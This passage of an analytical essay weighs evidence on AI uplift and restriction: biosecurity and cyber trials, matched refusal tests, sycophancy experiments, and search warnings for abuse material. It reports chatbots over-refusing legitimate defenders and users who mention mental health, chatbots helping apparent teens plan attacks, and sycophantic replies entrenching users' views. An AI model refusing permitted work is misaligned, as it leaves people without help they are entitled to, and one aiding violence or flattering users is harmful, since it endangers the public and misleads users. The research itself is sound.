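Another February 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found a much larger effect. In it, 57 novices worked on questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

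The interval from the on-screen study begins almost exactly where the laboratory one ends, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The obvious difference between the studies is what counted as success. On screen, participants only had to answer correctly, and four in five AI users got direct answers to key questions from the models. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, participants with a correct answer still had to keep cells alive for weeks.

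AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where people scored 0.58 without it and 0.53 with it. Everyone had received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, the paper substituted for the AI system. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

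The study was also only partly randomised. It assigned AI at random for the coding tasks, but six of the eight sets of questions went to ten people who alternated between having AI and not having it. Alternation controls for lasting differences in ability, since each person is compared with themselves. It is still weaker than random assignment, because people who know which condition comes next may pick or approach their questions differently. This probably can't explain an effect as large as the one the study found, but ten people are a small sample for estimating how much novices in general would gain.

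In the laboratory, too, lack of practical skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the cloning task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Only 29 people had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Poor technique had seemed to explain most of the failures because 56 of the 60 people who requested materials seemed to have chosen correctly, and 12 successes out of 56 is only 21%. But many of those 56 had requested wrong materials as well as right ones.

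The models often gave wrong advice, but according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. Better advice wouldn't necessarily bring everyone up to 41%, because the 29 people who made the right choice despite unreliable advice may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory.

### Trials with newer models

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of 157 people, run for the UK government's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI on three series of challenges, each representing an entire attack. Most differences in completion were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder series with or without AI. On the easiest series, AI raised completion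 by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills.

Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If AI did motivate them, it may affect how long people persist as well as how well they perform.

Safeguards make this trial hard to compare with the laboratory trial. Half of the AI users had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those users needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the effect of models that sometimes refuse, whereas Hong and colleagues came closer to measuring the uplift that safeguards are supposed to remove.

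Both trials used 2025 models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported two biology trials with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. These tested written plans rather than laboratory work. In the trial on virology protocols, participants who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. Since people did better with Opus 4.5 than with the newer Opus 4.6, some of these differences may come from chance or from who took part.

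By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its newest models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. That judgement concerns what the models can do and doesn't give a value for r. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about what future trials with more advanced models could find. The 5.2% figure therefore describes novices working with models that are more than a year old, and it would be a mistake to treat it as current.

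Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, makes a similar point in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months and checking each new model with quicker tests in between. At $1.9 million, the trial cost about as much as some well-known biology benchmarks, and Righetti considers skilled staff harder to find than money. The proposal depends on companies being able to tighten their safeguards if a trial's results are worrying, so it doesn't work for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

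Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since good ones take months to develop. An interval that reaches 2.62 does not rule out meaningful help to novices who want biological weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out such help either, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

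### Assigned and chosen use in one trial

Randomisation protects against confounding only when comparing the randomly assigned groups. Members of the AI group in the laboratory still chose how much to use the models, and some hardly used them while others used them heavily. Heavier use did not clearly predict success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). This doesn't show that the models were useless, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

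A trial of chatbots and wellbeing allows a clearer comparison of assigned and chosen use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

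| Comparison | Who decided | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or voice, and type of subject | Chance | No significant effect on any of the four measures | Whether the kind of conversation changes wellbeing |
| More or less time with the chatbot | The user | Heavier users did worse on all four | Which users are worse off, but not why |

Every group used the chatbot, and nobody was assigned to use it a lot or a little, so the randomised comparisons don't measure the effect of heavy use. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the second result is all confounding, with lonely people talking to chatbots more. Long conversations may well have made some people lonelier by replacing time with friends.

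Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial loneliness. That removes part of the confounding, but a person whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking to the chatbot more. Harmful intent can change just as quickly, so adjusting for users' initial intent would also remove only part of the confounding.

An early version of the paper reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but that their advantage over text chatbots shrank at high levels of use. The comparison among heavy users is only partly randomised. The voice and text groups as a whole were similar, but the people who became heavy users of voice may differ from those who became heavy users of text.

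Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomising something that changes how much people use the chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that daily reminders sent to a random half of the participants raise their use from 5 to 10 minutes a day and their loneliness score by 0.02. Among people who choose their own use, suppose each extra 5 minutes goes with a score that is 0.10 higher. The chatbot would then account for about a fifth of the association, and confounding for the rest. This assumes that the reminders affect loneliness only by changing use, and that chatbot use affects the people who respond to reminders in the same way as everyone else.

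Risky prompts resemble the second row of the table because users choose to send them. Even a perfect trial of one chatbot feature would not show whether the link between such prompts and violence is causal unless the feature changed which answers people received.

### Would people with harmful intent gain as much?

A trial estimates the average effect on its own volunteers, who in these trials presumably didn't want to hurt anyone. But r in the formula is the effect on users with harmful intent, and in particular on those who ask, and randomisation doesn't correct for this difference.

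People with intent might gain more from AI than the trial participants did. The laboratory trial offered at most 156 hours, while a determined person could work for a year and become much better at using AI. Righetti points out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them diagnose problems. Other people may also build tools on top of a model that make it more useful to novices. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

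Attackers might also gain less. The trial provided a working laboratory, materials and pay, so advice was often the main thing participants lacked. An attacker may lack those things too, or may have enough training not to need the advice. Righetti says that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Zhang and colleagues, whose result looks more alarming, say it is an open question whether their on-screen result would carry over to laboratory work.

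Hong and colleagues checked whether the benefit for cell culture depended on participants' reasoning ability or their earlier experience with biology or AI. They found no clear evidence that it did, but a trial of 153 people could easily miss such differences, and none of these traits measures intent.

The people who would benefit most from AI may also be the most likely to ask it for help. Suppose that answers raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points for a fifth of people with intent and do nothing for the others. A trial that gave AI to a random sample of people with intent would find an average rise of 2 points. If only those who benefit ask, the rise among askers is 10 points, and an analyst who used the trial's figure for r would underestimate fivefold the harm that restriction prevents. Researchers could look for this pattern by asking volunteers whether they would choose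 to use AI, then randomising everyone and comparing the effect in those who said they would with the effect in those who said they wouldn't.

Skill may matter as much as intent. The laboratory trial covered only one kind of threat, a novice who needs help with practical work. According to Righetti, trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. The cyber trial is weak evidence that novices gain more than skilled people, but a smaller gain could still lead to more harm if skilled attackers choose targets where an attack does more damage.

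### What blocked tools hide

Hong and colleagues blocked all AI tools for the internet group. Only four of its 76 members later reported occasional use of AI for help with the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding several companies' models to internet access, which is larger than the effect that a block by a single company would remove.

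Suppose 6% of people complete a task with the internet alone, 10% with a free open-weight model and 11% with the best commercial model. A trial that compared the first group with the last would find an uplift of 5 percentage points. But if everyone blocked from the commercial model switches to the open-weight model, the block lowers the success rate by only 1 point. If half of them switch and the rest use the internet alone, it lowers the rate by 3 points. Adding a third group to the trial, with access to the open-weight model, would measure how much that model helps, but not how many blocked people would switch to it.

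Participants in the laboratory trial also couldn't email or message anyone, or post questions on forums. Hong and colleagues wanted to imitate a novice who learns without help from other people. AI may add less for someone with a knowledgeable friend than it did in the trial, because the friend already answers many of the same questions.

Neither the on-screen study nor the cyber trial assigned refusals at random, so neither measures how much refusals reduced success. Almost 90% of the AI users in the on-screen study gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, while half of those in the cyber trial met at least one refusal. A better test would randomly assign people to a model that refuses or to the same model without refusals, and let both groups use any other tool. The difference in success between the groups would then include the effect of people switching to other tools, at least for the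 kind of people who volunteer.

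## Tests of how chatbots answer different users

On the evocative path, a user's disposition shows in the wording of their prompt, and the wording affects the chatbot's reply. The strength of this effect is hard to measure from chat logs because angry and curious users usually ask for different things.

A *matched test* removes that difference. Researchers take one technical request, attach different purposes or personal details to it, and send each version to the same model. If the replies vary more between versions than between repeated runs of one version, the added words caused the extra variation.

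### The same request with a different purpose

The AI security company Irregular published a simple example in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026). Two requests for identical actions on a computer system differed only in their opening text, and three leading models refused one and complied with the other. This pair shows that opening text alone can change whether a model complies, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

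Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models the same terrorism-related requests with an explicitly harmful purpose, no particular purpose or a benign one. The models complied with 17% of requests when the purpose was harmful and 42% when it was benign, according to *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). The tests were all single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

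Some of those answers may have been useful to an attacker. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that Tech Against Terrorism also ran equivalent web searches and graded what the models added. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what an ordinary search would return. But software and graders judged the text, and nobody tried to use it, so this test is closer to the on-screen biology study than to the laboratory trial.

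Stated purpose seems to matter less for scientific misconduct. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, had a model rewrite requests one feature at a time and sent both versions to eight models. Replacing the aim of misleading people with the aim of improving a document lowered refusals only from 44.2% to 41%. The test used 13 requests, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8. Stating the user's personal motive raised refusals from 55% to 63%. Purpose may have had little effect because inventing data is improper whatever the reason, whereas a request to search a computer system for passwords could come from the system's owner.

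The models in that study could usually recognise the misconduct in requests they failed to refuse. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked separately whether the most covertly worded requests involved misconduct, the models identified it in 91% of them, but they refused only 33% when asked to do the work. Telling the models to assess each request before responding raised the refusal rate from 58% to 87% for improper requests overall, and from 2% to 6% for legitimate ones.

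### The same request from a different user

Researchers can also hold the purpose fixed and change what the model is told about the user. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) used 176 tasks in which a model uses software tools, each in a harmful and a harmless version. Some runs began with a short biography of the user as a project coordinator who likes films and travel. Others added one sentence saying that the user had a mental health condition.

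| Share of tasks refused | No biography | Biography | Biography and mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless tasks | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful tasks | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful tasks | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2, harmful tasks | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, harmful tasks | 44.3% | 50.0% | 47.2% |

With the extra caution, Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate rose by 18 points on the harmless tasks but by only about 1 point on the harmful ones, because the model already refused nearly all of those.

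The effect of the mental health sentence was usually modest, and for some models it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The biography alone often had as large an effect, although liking films does not suggest danger. Yildirim leaves open whether the models treat a mental health condition as a sign of vulnerability, react to a keyword or reflect a stigma. Whatever the reason, a mental health condition is not harmful intent, and people who mention one may get less help with ordinary tasks.

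### Refusals to defenders

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks, which makes their requests look like attackers' requests. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of those about securing a system's configuration and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. A refusal in a real emergency could leave a system exposed, so restricting these requests could cause harm as well as prevent it.

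The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission or were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Neither comparison used matched requests, so the second difference may arise because students mentioned their permission mainly when they were asking for something that sounded dangerous.

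Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the statements of permission and tried again, and refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but the paper describes rewriting the *refused* requests. If the researchers didn't also rerun the answered ones, the rate could only stay the same or fall, and some of the fall may be chance variation between runs. They could have measured how much by also resending the refused requests unchanged.

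Other figures in the study also warrant caution. Requests with both attack vocabulary and a statement of permission had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests. The software also overcounted refusals. In a sample of 200 responses, it classified 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classified 35%. The three models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

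In Tech Against Terrorism's test, models complied more when users stated a benign purpose than when they stated an openly harmful one. In Campbell and colleagues' test, models seemed to comply less when users claimed to have permission than when they said nothing about it. Both results would make sense if models comply least with users who announce harm, more with users who volunteer a justification, and most with users who just ask.

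### Ten chatbots and apparent attackers

The best-known test had no matched comparison. In November and December 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys to open accounts on ten popular chatbots. They acted out 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

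The results came out in March 2026. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of its responses.

This is good evidence that many chatbots in late 2025 did not react strongly enough to clear warning signs. It does not show how much they reacted, because nobody asked the same questions without the signs. A chatbot that helped in 60% of responses might have helped an ordinary user in 95%, or in the same 60%. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour.

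eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* reports that the chatbots often became more dangerous as the chats moved gradually from grievance and distress to planning. But the questions also changed as the chats went on. To find out whether a long conversation weakens a chatbot's caution, the researchers would have had to ask the same final question at the start of a new chat.

The center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that a user can go from a vague impulse to an actionable plan within minutes. The test measured the help chatbots gave, but it couldn't show whether they turn an impulse into a plan, because the researchers had no violent impulse. Some of the help was also easy to replace. For example, ChatGPT supplied maps of a high school campus, which a local attacker might not need.

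### Why a prompt is weak evidence of intent

Someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to hide it, so a chatbot that bases its answers on users' stated purposes will distinguish candid users from secretive ones better than it distinguishes dangerous users from harmless ones.

In the invented example of a chatbot with 100,000 users, 600 people with harmful intent and 1,980 without it ask risky questions. Suppose that 60 of the 600 state their purpose, and that the chatbot complies at the two rates Tech Against Terrorism found, 17% for those 60 and 42% for everyone else. It answers 237 of the 600 people with harmful intent, or 39.5%, and 832 of the 1,980 others, or 42%. The chatbot complies much less often when people state a harmful purpose, but it refuses people with and without harmful intent at almost the same rate because most of those with intent don't state it.

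A determined user can also rephrase the request. In the formula for harm prevented, this works like substitution, except that the user gets the help from the same chatbot. A harmless user who expected an answer may give up. The refusal could still be useful against the 60 candid users if their intent passes quickly.

Linder and colleagues conclude that a system usually can't infer intent from a single request and should judge the request's technical content instead. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* summarises their five criteria: how much of an attack the reply would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the reply supplies, how useful it is to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The first three help estimate how much harm a refusal could prevent, and the last two how much it would hinder defenders and other legitimate users.

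A rule based only on content would close the evocative path, because everyone who made the same request would get the same reply. A company's records would be easier to interpret, but the rule would ignore open threats, one of the few cases where wording is good evidence of intent. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule can also miss harm that builds up over many requests. They suggest giving more access to users who verify their identity, which relies on evidence from outside the chat.

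Chatbots could also ask clarifying questions before refusing, which both chatbot users and mental health professionals wanted in interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026). One user had been chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot took it as a request for medical advice. A question would probably have cleared this up, but it would do less to identify someone who was willing to lie.

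The form of a refusal may affect what users do next. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated replies to requests that came with either a benign or a malicious motive. The motive had almost no effect on their reactions, but general information without actionable detail drew less than half as many negative reactions as a flat refusal. If frustration drives users to other chatbots, such replies could keep some from switching. However, participants only imagined having the motives, and the study did not track what they did afterwards.

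### Whether replies change the user

A chatbot's reply may also change the user's disposition. The main worry is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. An angry user might get sympathetic replies, become angrier, and then get more of them.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this could mislead even a perfectly rational person. In its experiment, 557 participants tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all the numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot offered another sequence that obeyed the rule. Someone who guessed that the numbers rise by two might receive 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess without testing it.

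Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the first sequence and d₁ the next one. If people draw their guesses from their current beliefs, and the chatbot picks examples that fit each guess, then averaged over all guesses and examples:

Expected p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The group's average belief therefore stays the same and gets no closer to the truth. But each person sees more and more examples that fit the original guess and becomes surer of it. They mistakenly treat the examples as independent evidence, when the guess determined which ones appeared.

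Among participants who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got sequences from a random list prepared in advance. Confidence rose about as much with the ordinary chatbot as with one told to confirm every guess. With a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and agreeable, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery alone did not explain the failures. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than tone.

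Personal conflicts are closer to the grievances behind violence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic version left people about 1 point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented disputes.

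*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports contrary evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot made 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push these people apart.

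The results conflict less than they appear to. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot, so their experiments can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann point this out, and their own study included a group without a chatbot. They also tested an even more sycophantic version, which weakened the convergence but didn't push people further apart than if they had decided alone. In both studies, people stayed closer to where they had started when the chatbot was more agreeable.

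To decide how its chatbot should talk to angry users, a company needs to compare one kind of reply with another, and both studies suggest that less agreement would help. If the company is deciding whether to ban those users, it needs a comparison with no chatbot. A ban could remove a moderating influence if Conlon and Schwardmann's result applied to grievances. That is far from certain, because their participants were making short, mostly financial decisions, while a person with a grudge may talk to a chatbot for months.

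*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) studied conversations between chatbots and users who had posted toxic comments online. Hostility appeared in 29% of conversations with the first set of approaches and 11% with a revised set. Some self-reflection appeared in 12% with the first set and 34% with the revised one. The two sets ran in separate waves, so differences between the participants may explain some of the change. The figures also cover only what people wrote to the chatbot, and someone who is polite to a chatbot may still insult people elsewhere.

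For delusions and violence, the evidence is mostly observational or anecdotal. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) classified messages from real chats, with a category for replies that validate a user's anger or violent feelings without endorsing violence. That category includes replies that steer the user towards safe ways of coping, so it combines replies that might inflame a user with replies that might calm them. Violent feelings also prompt such replies, so finding the two together would not show which caused the other.

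Individual cases have the same problem. Security Management reports that a Finnish 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits claim that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent thinking. Months of conversation could have strengthened a plan, but someone who already had a strong plan could also have kept talking to the chatbot for months. The Combating Terrorism Center's article argues that small nudges add up over a long conversation. This is plausible, but a benchmark of single questions can't test it.

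If replies do strengthen intent, changing them can prevent harm even when withholding information can't. For example, 5% of the 600 askers with intent might do harm without the chatbot, and its agreeable manner might raise that to 6% while its information makes no difference. Making the chatbot less agreeable would then prevent 6 harms, while having it withhold information but stay as agreeable would prevent none. If the change in manner drove a third of these users to a rival as agreeable as the original chatbot, it would prevent 4 harms.

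The experiments give conflicting evidence about how many users would leave. Participants in both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and enjoyed it less than the ordinary one. People may like some agreement but tire of more. If so, a company could reduce it somewhat without losing many users.

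### Replies that use earlier context

A series of conversations can reveal more about a user's intent than a single prompt. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that ChatGPT would take more account of earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence towards others. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of these signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. ChatGPT may then refuse to give details, try to calm the user or suggest other help.

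OpenAI tested this on conversations that imitate high-risk situations:

| Test | Violence towards others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement within one long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Improvement across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% | 39% |

These are increases in how often ChatGPT gave the response OpenAI intended, but the announcement doesn't include the starting rates. If the percentages are relative, a 16% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 58% or from 80% to 93%. The second would leave far fewer unsafe replies.

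The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Accuracy matters more in a summary than in a single reply, because a mistake could make ChatGPT more cautious with a harmless user in later chats. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries in everyday conversations. But these conversations include few of the users most at risk of a mistaken refusal, who are people who are distressed or angry but don't intend to hurt anyone.

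Researchers could cover that group with a matched test, sending the same final request after each of three histories: one of violent planning, one of distress without any threat, and an ordinary one. A system that recognises intent should become much more cautious after the first than after the second. If it became equally cautious after both, it would be reacting to distress, much as some models in Yildirim's study refused harmless tasks more often after a user mentioned a mental health condition.

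None of OpenAI's published figures measure harm to people. OpenAI could estimate the effect on harm by introducing the next such change for a random half of accounts, but it would need information from outside its logs to learn what users did afterwards.

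## Warnings and blocks on illegal searches

Like OpenAI, search engines and pornography sites can't tell from their own logs what people do elsewhere. But they have had longer to study the problem, because they have been blocking searches for child sexual abuse material or showing warnings for over a decade. A block withholds the material, while a warning is meant to change the searcher's mind, much like the adverts that police have shown to people seeking cyberattacks for hire.

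A system set up by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity, has shown more than 70 million warnings in two years to people looking for abuse material on services including Google, TikTok and ChatGPT, according to Gaydio's *More than 70 million warnings sent to people*. Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* reports that almost 700,000 people clicked through to the charity's support service, or about one person for every hundred warnings.

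Unlike reading instructions for a weapon, viewing images of child abuse harms the child again even if the viewer does nothing else. Preventing a viewing prevents that harm, but a block can still fail if people find the images elsewhere. Viewing may also lead people to abuse children in person, but confounding makes this harder to establish, because a sexual interest in children could cause both the viewing and the abuse.

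### The 2013 search blocks

In July 2013, the British prime minister, David Cameron, called on Google and Microsoft to stop people from finding abuse material through their search engines. In November, both companies announced that they were removing it from their results, filtering searches and showing warnings. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, used Google data from January 2011 to August 2014 to track searches for 72 English terms closely associated with the material. Searches for these terms fell by 67%, while searches for adult pornography stayed level.

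The fall began in July, when Cameron's demand made headlines, four months before the companies announced the blocks. Steel writes that the companies introduced their controls in mid-2013, so some filters may already have been running. If not, the early part of the fall must have had another cause, such as searchers' fear of being watched.

Yandex, a Russian search engine, did not filter searches for abuse material. If many of Google's users had moved there, these searches should have risen on Yandex, but they stayed flat. This is fairly strong evidence that few of them did, because Google is so much bigger. In an invented example where people made 900 of these searches on Google for every 100 on Yandex, a 67% fall would remove 603 searches from Google. If a tenth of those had moved to Yandex, its total would have risen by 60%.

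Steel also uses Yandex as evidence that interest in the material had not fallen everywhere. The two uses can conflict, because a general decline in interest and an influx from Google could cancel out, but this is unlikely because they would have to be almost exactly the same size.

Some people had probably switched from Google to Yandex before the blocks. American queries on Yandex were 33 times as likely to seek abuse material as the average query there, but only 2.4 times as likely to seek adult pornography. Since the total did not rise after July 2013, Steel infers that these Americans had already found Yandex. If so, the most determined searchers had already stopped using Google for this purpose and would have contributed nothing to the fall there.

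Yandex is also only one place people could have gone. Steel did not test whether they moved to file-sharing networks or to Tor, software that hides users' identities and gives access to the hidden sites known as the dark web.

### Pornhub's warning and chatbot

In February 2021, Pornhub began showing British users a warning when they searched for terms associated with abuse material. In March 2022, it added a chatbot called reThink, which gave scripted replies and directed people to Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's anonymous helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) counted about 2.8 million displays of the chatbot by August 2023. These led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 clicks to the Stop It Now website and about 68 calls and chats.

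The evaluation is better known for finding that, of the 2.18 million sessions that triggered a warning between May 2022 and April 2023, almost 82% triggered only one. This does not show that the warning stopped people from searching again, because nobody knows how many would have searched only once anyway. Every user who searched for these terms got the warning, so there was no untreated group, and Pornhub's data did not cover the period before the warning began.

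That number could be too high. Sessions with a single warning contained about 25 searches on average, so the user could have moved on for reasons other than the warning. Some of the terms that triggered warnings were ambiguous. Pornhub also identified sessions by a browser cookie, so someone who searched again in a private window or on another device would look like two people who each stopped after one warning.

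The nearest thing to a control came in July 2023, when Pornhub switched the chatbot off for about a month but kept the warning:

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning | 0.088% |

The share of searches that triggered a warning was 8% to 20% lower with the chatbot than without it, which suggests that the chatbot discouraged some searches. However, Pornhub had changed the warning's wording twice in the two months before the chatbot was switched off. After the chatbot returned in August, the share did not differ significantly from its level before the chatbot existed. At best, the table measures the effect of the chatbot, not of the warning itself.

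Some people who contacted the helpline after seeing the warning were afraid that they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Some wanted help to change their behaviour, and others wanted technical support to get rid of the warning so that they could carry on.

### Trials with decoy websites

To find out how many people would turn back without a warning, researchers need a group that doesn't see one. They can't ethically send people to real abuse material, so a team led by Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor in Tasmania, built decoy websites for three trials. Two trials used a site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, in which the performers are only just adults. The third used a site that appeared to let men share sexual images. In each trial, the team randomly assigned visitors to go straight to the site's landing page or to see a warning first, then recorded whether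 they tried to enter.

*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022) tested four warnings in the first trial. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) tested a warning to men aged 18 to 32 that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a deterrent message with offers of therapeutic help.

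| Trial | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, 2022 | 419 in five groups | 73% | 48% to 62% |
| Image-sharing site, 2022 | 528 in three groups | 60% | 43% with text, 38% with text and an animation |
| "Barely legal" site, 2024 | 117, 120 and 137 in the three warning groups | About 75% | 35% to 47% |

These trials are the best evidence that a warning can itself change what people do, because people were randomly assigned to see one or not. They also show how misleading a figure like Pornhub's 82% can be. In the first trial, 52% of the people who saw the most effective warning turned back, but so did 27% of those who saw none. The warning therefore accounted for 25 percentage points, and an analyst without a control group would have estimated about twice its real effect.

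Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) report in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* that messages about the law were the most effective in the first trial, while the effects of messages about harm were not statistically reliable. Offers of therapy also worked in the 2024 trial, and adding an image to a warning did not make it more effective.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives these warnings its top rating, "Effective", based on such trials. It describes people who did not click "enter" as having desisted, which overstates what declining one click shows. The "barely legal" sites advertised something that is lawful and easy to find elsewhere, so visitors lost very little by turning back. Someone who wants actual abuse material has fewer alternatives and may want it more, so they would probably be harder to deter.

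### Google's revised warning

Since November 2013, Google has shown a notice above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material. In most countries, the notice mainly told people how to report the material. In February 2025, Google replaced it in 11 countries with a message about the consequences of looking for the material and where to get confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google staff and outside experts, measured whether people who searched for the material did so again in the same session.

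Google gave everybody in a country the new message at once, so the researchers could not compare users at random. They used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in an untreated one:

Effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of sessions with a repeat search falls from 40% to 37.2% in countries with the new message and rises from 35% to 36% in countries without it. The estimated effect is a fall of 3.8 points, which is the 2.8-point fall in the first group plus the 1-point rise in the second. Comparing the first group before and after the launch would show only the 2.8-point fall. Comparing the two groups only after the launch would suggest that the message increased repeat searches, because the countries that received it started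 from a higher level.

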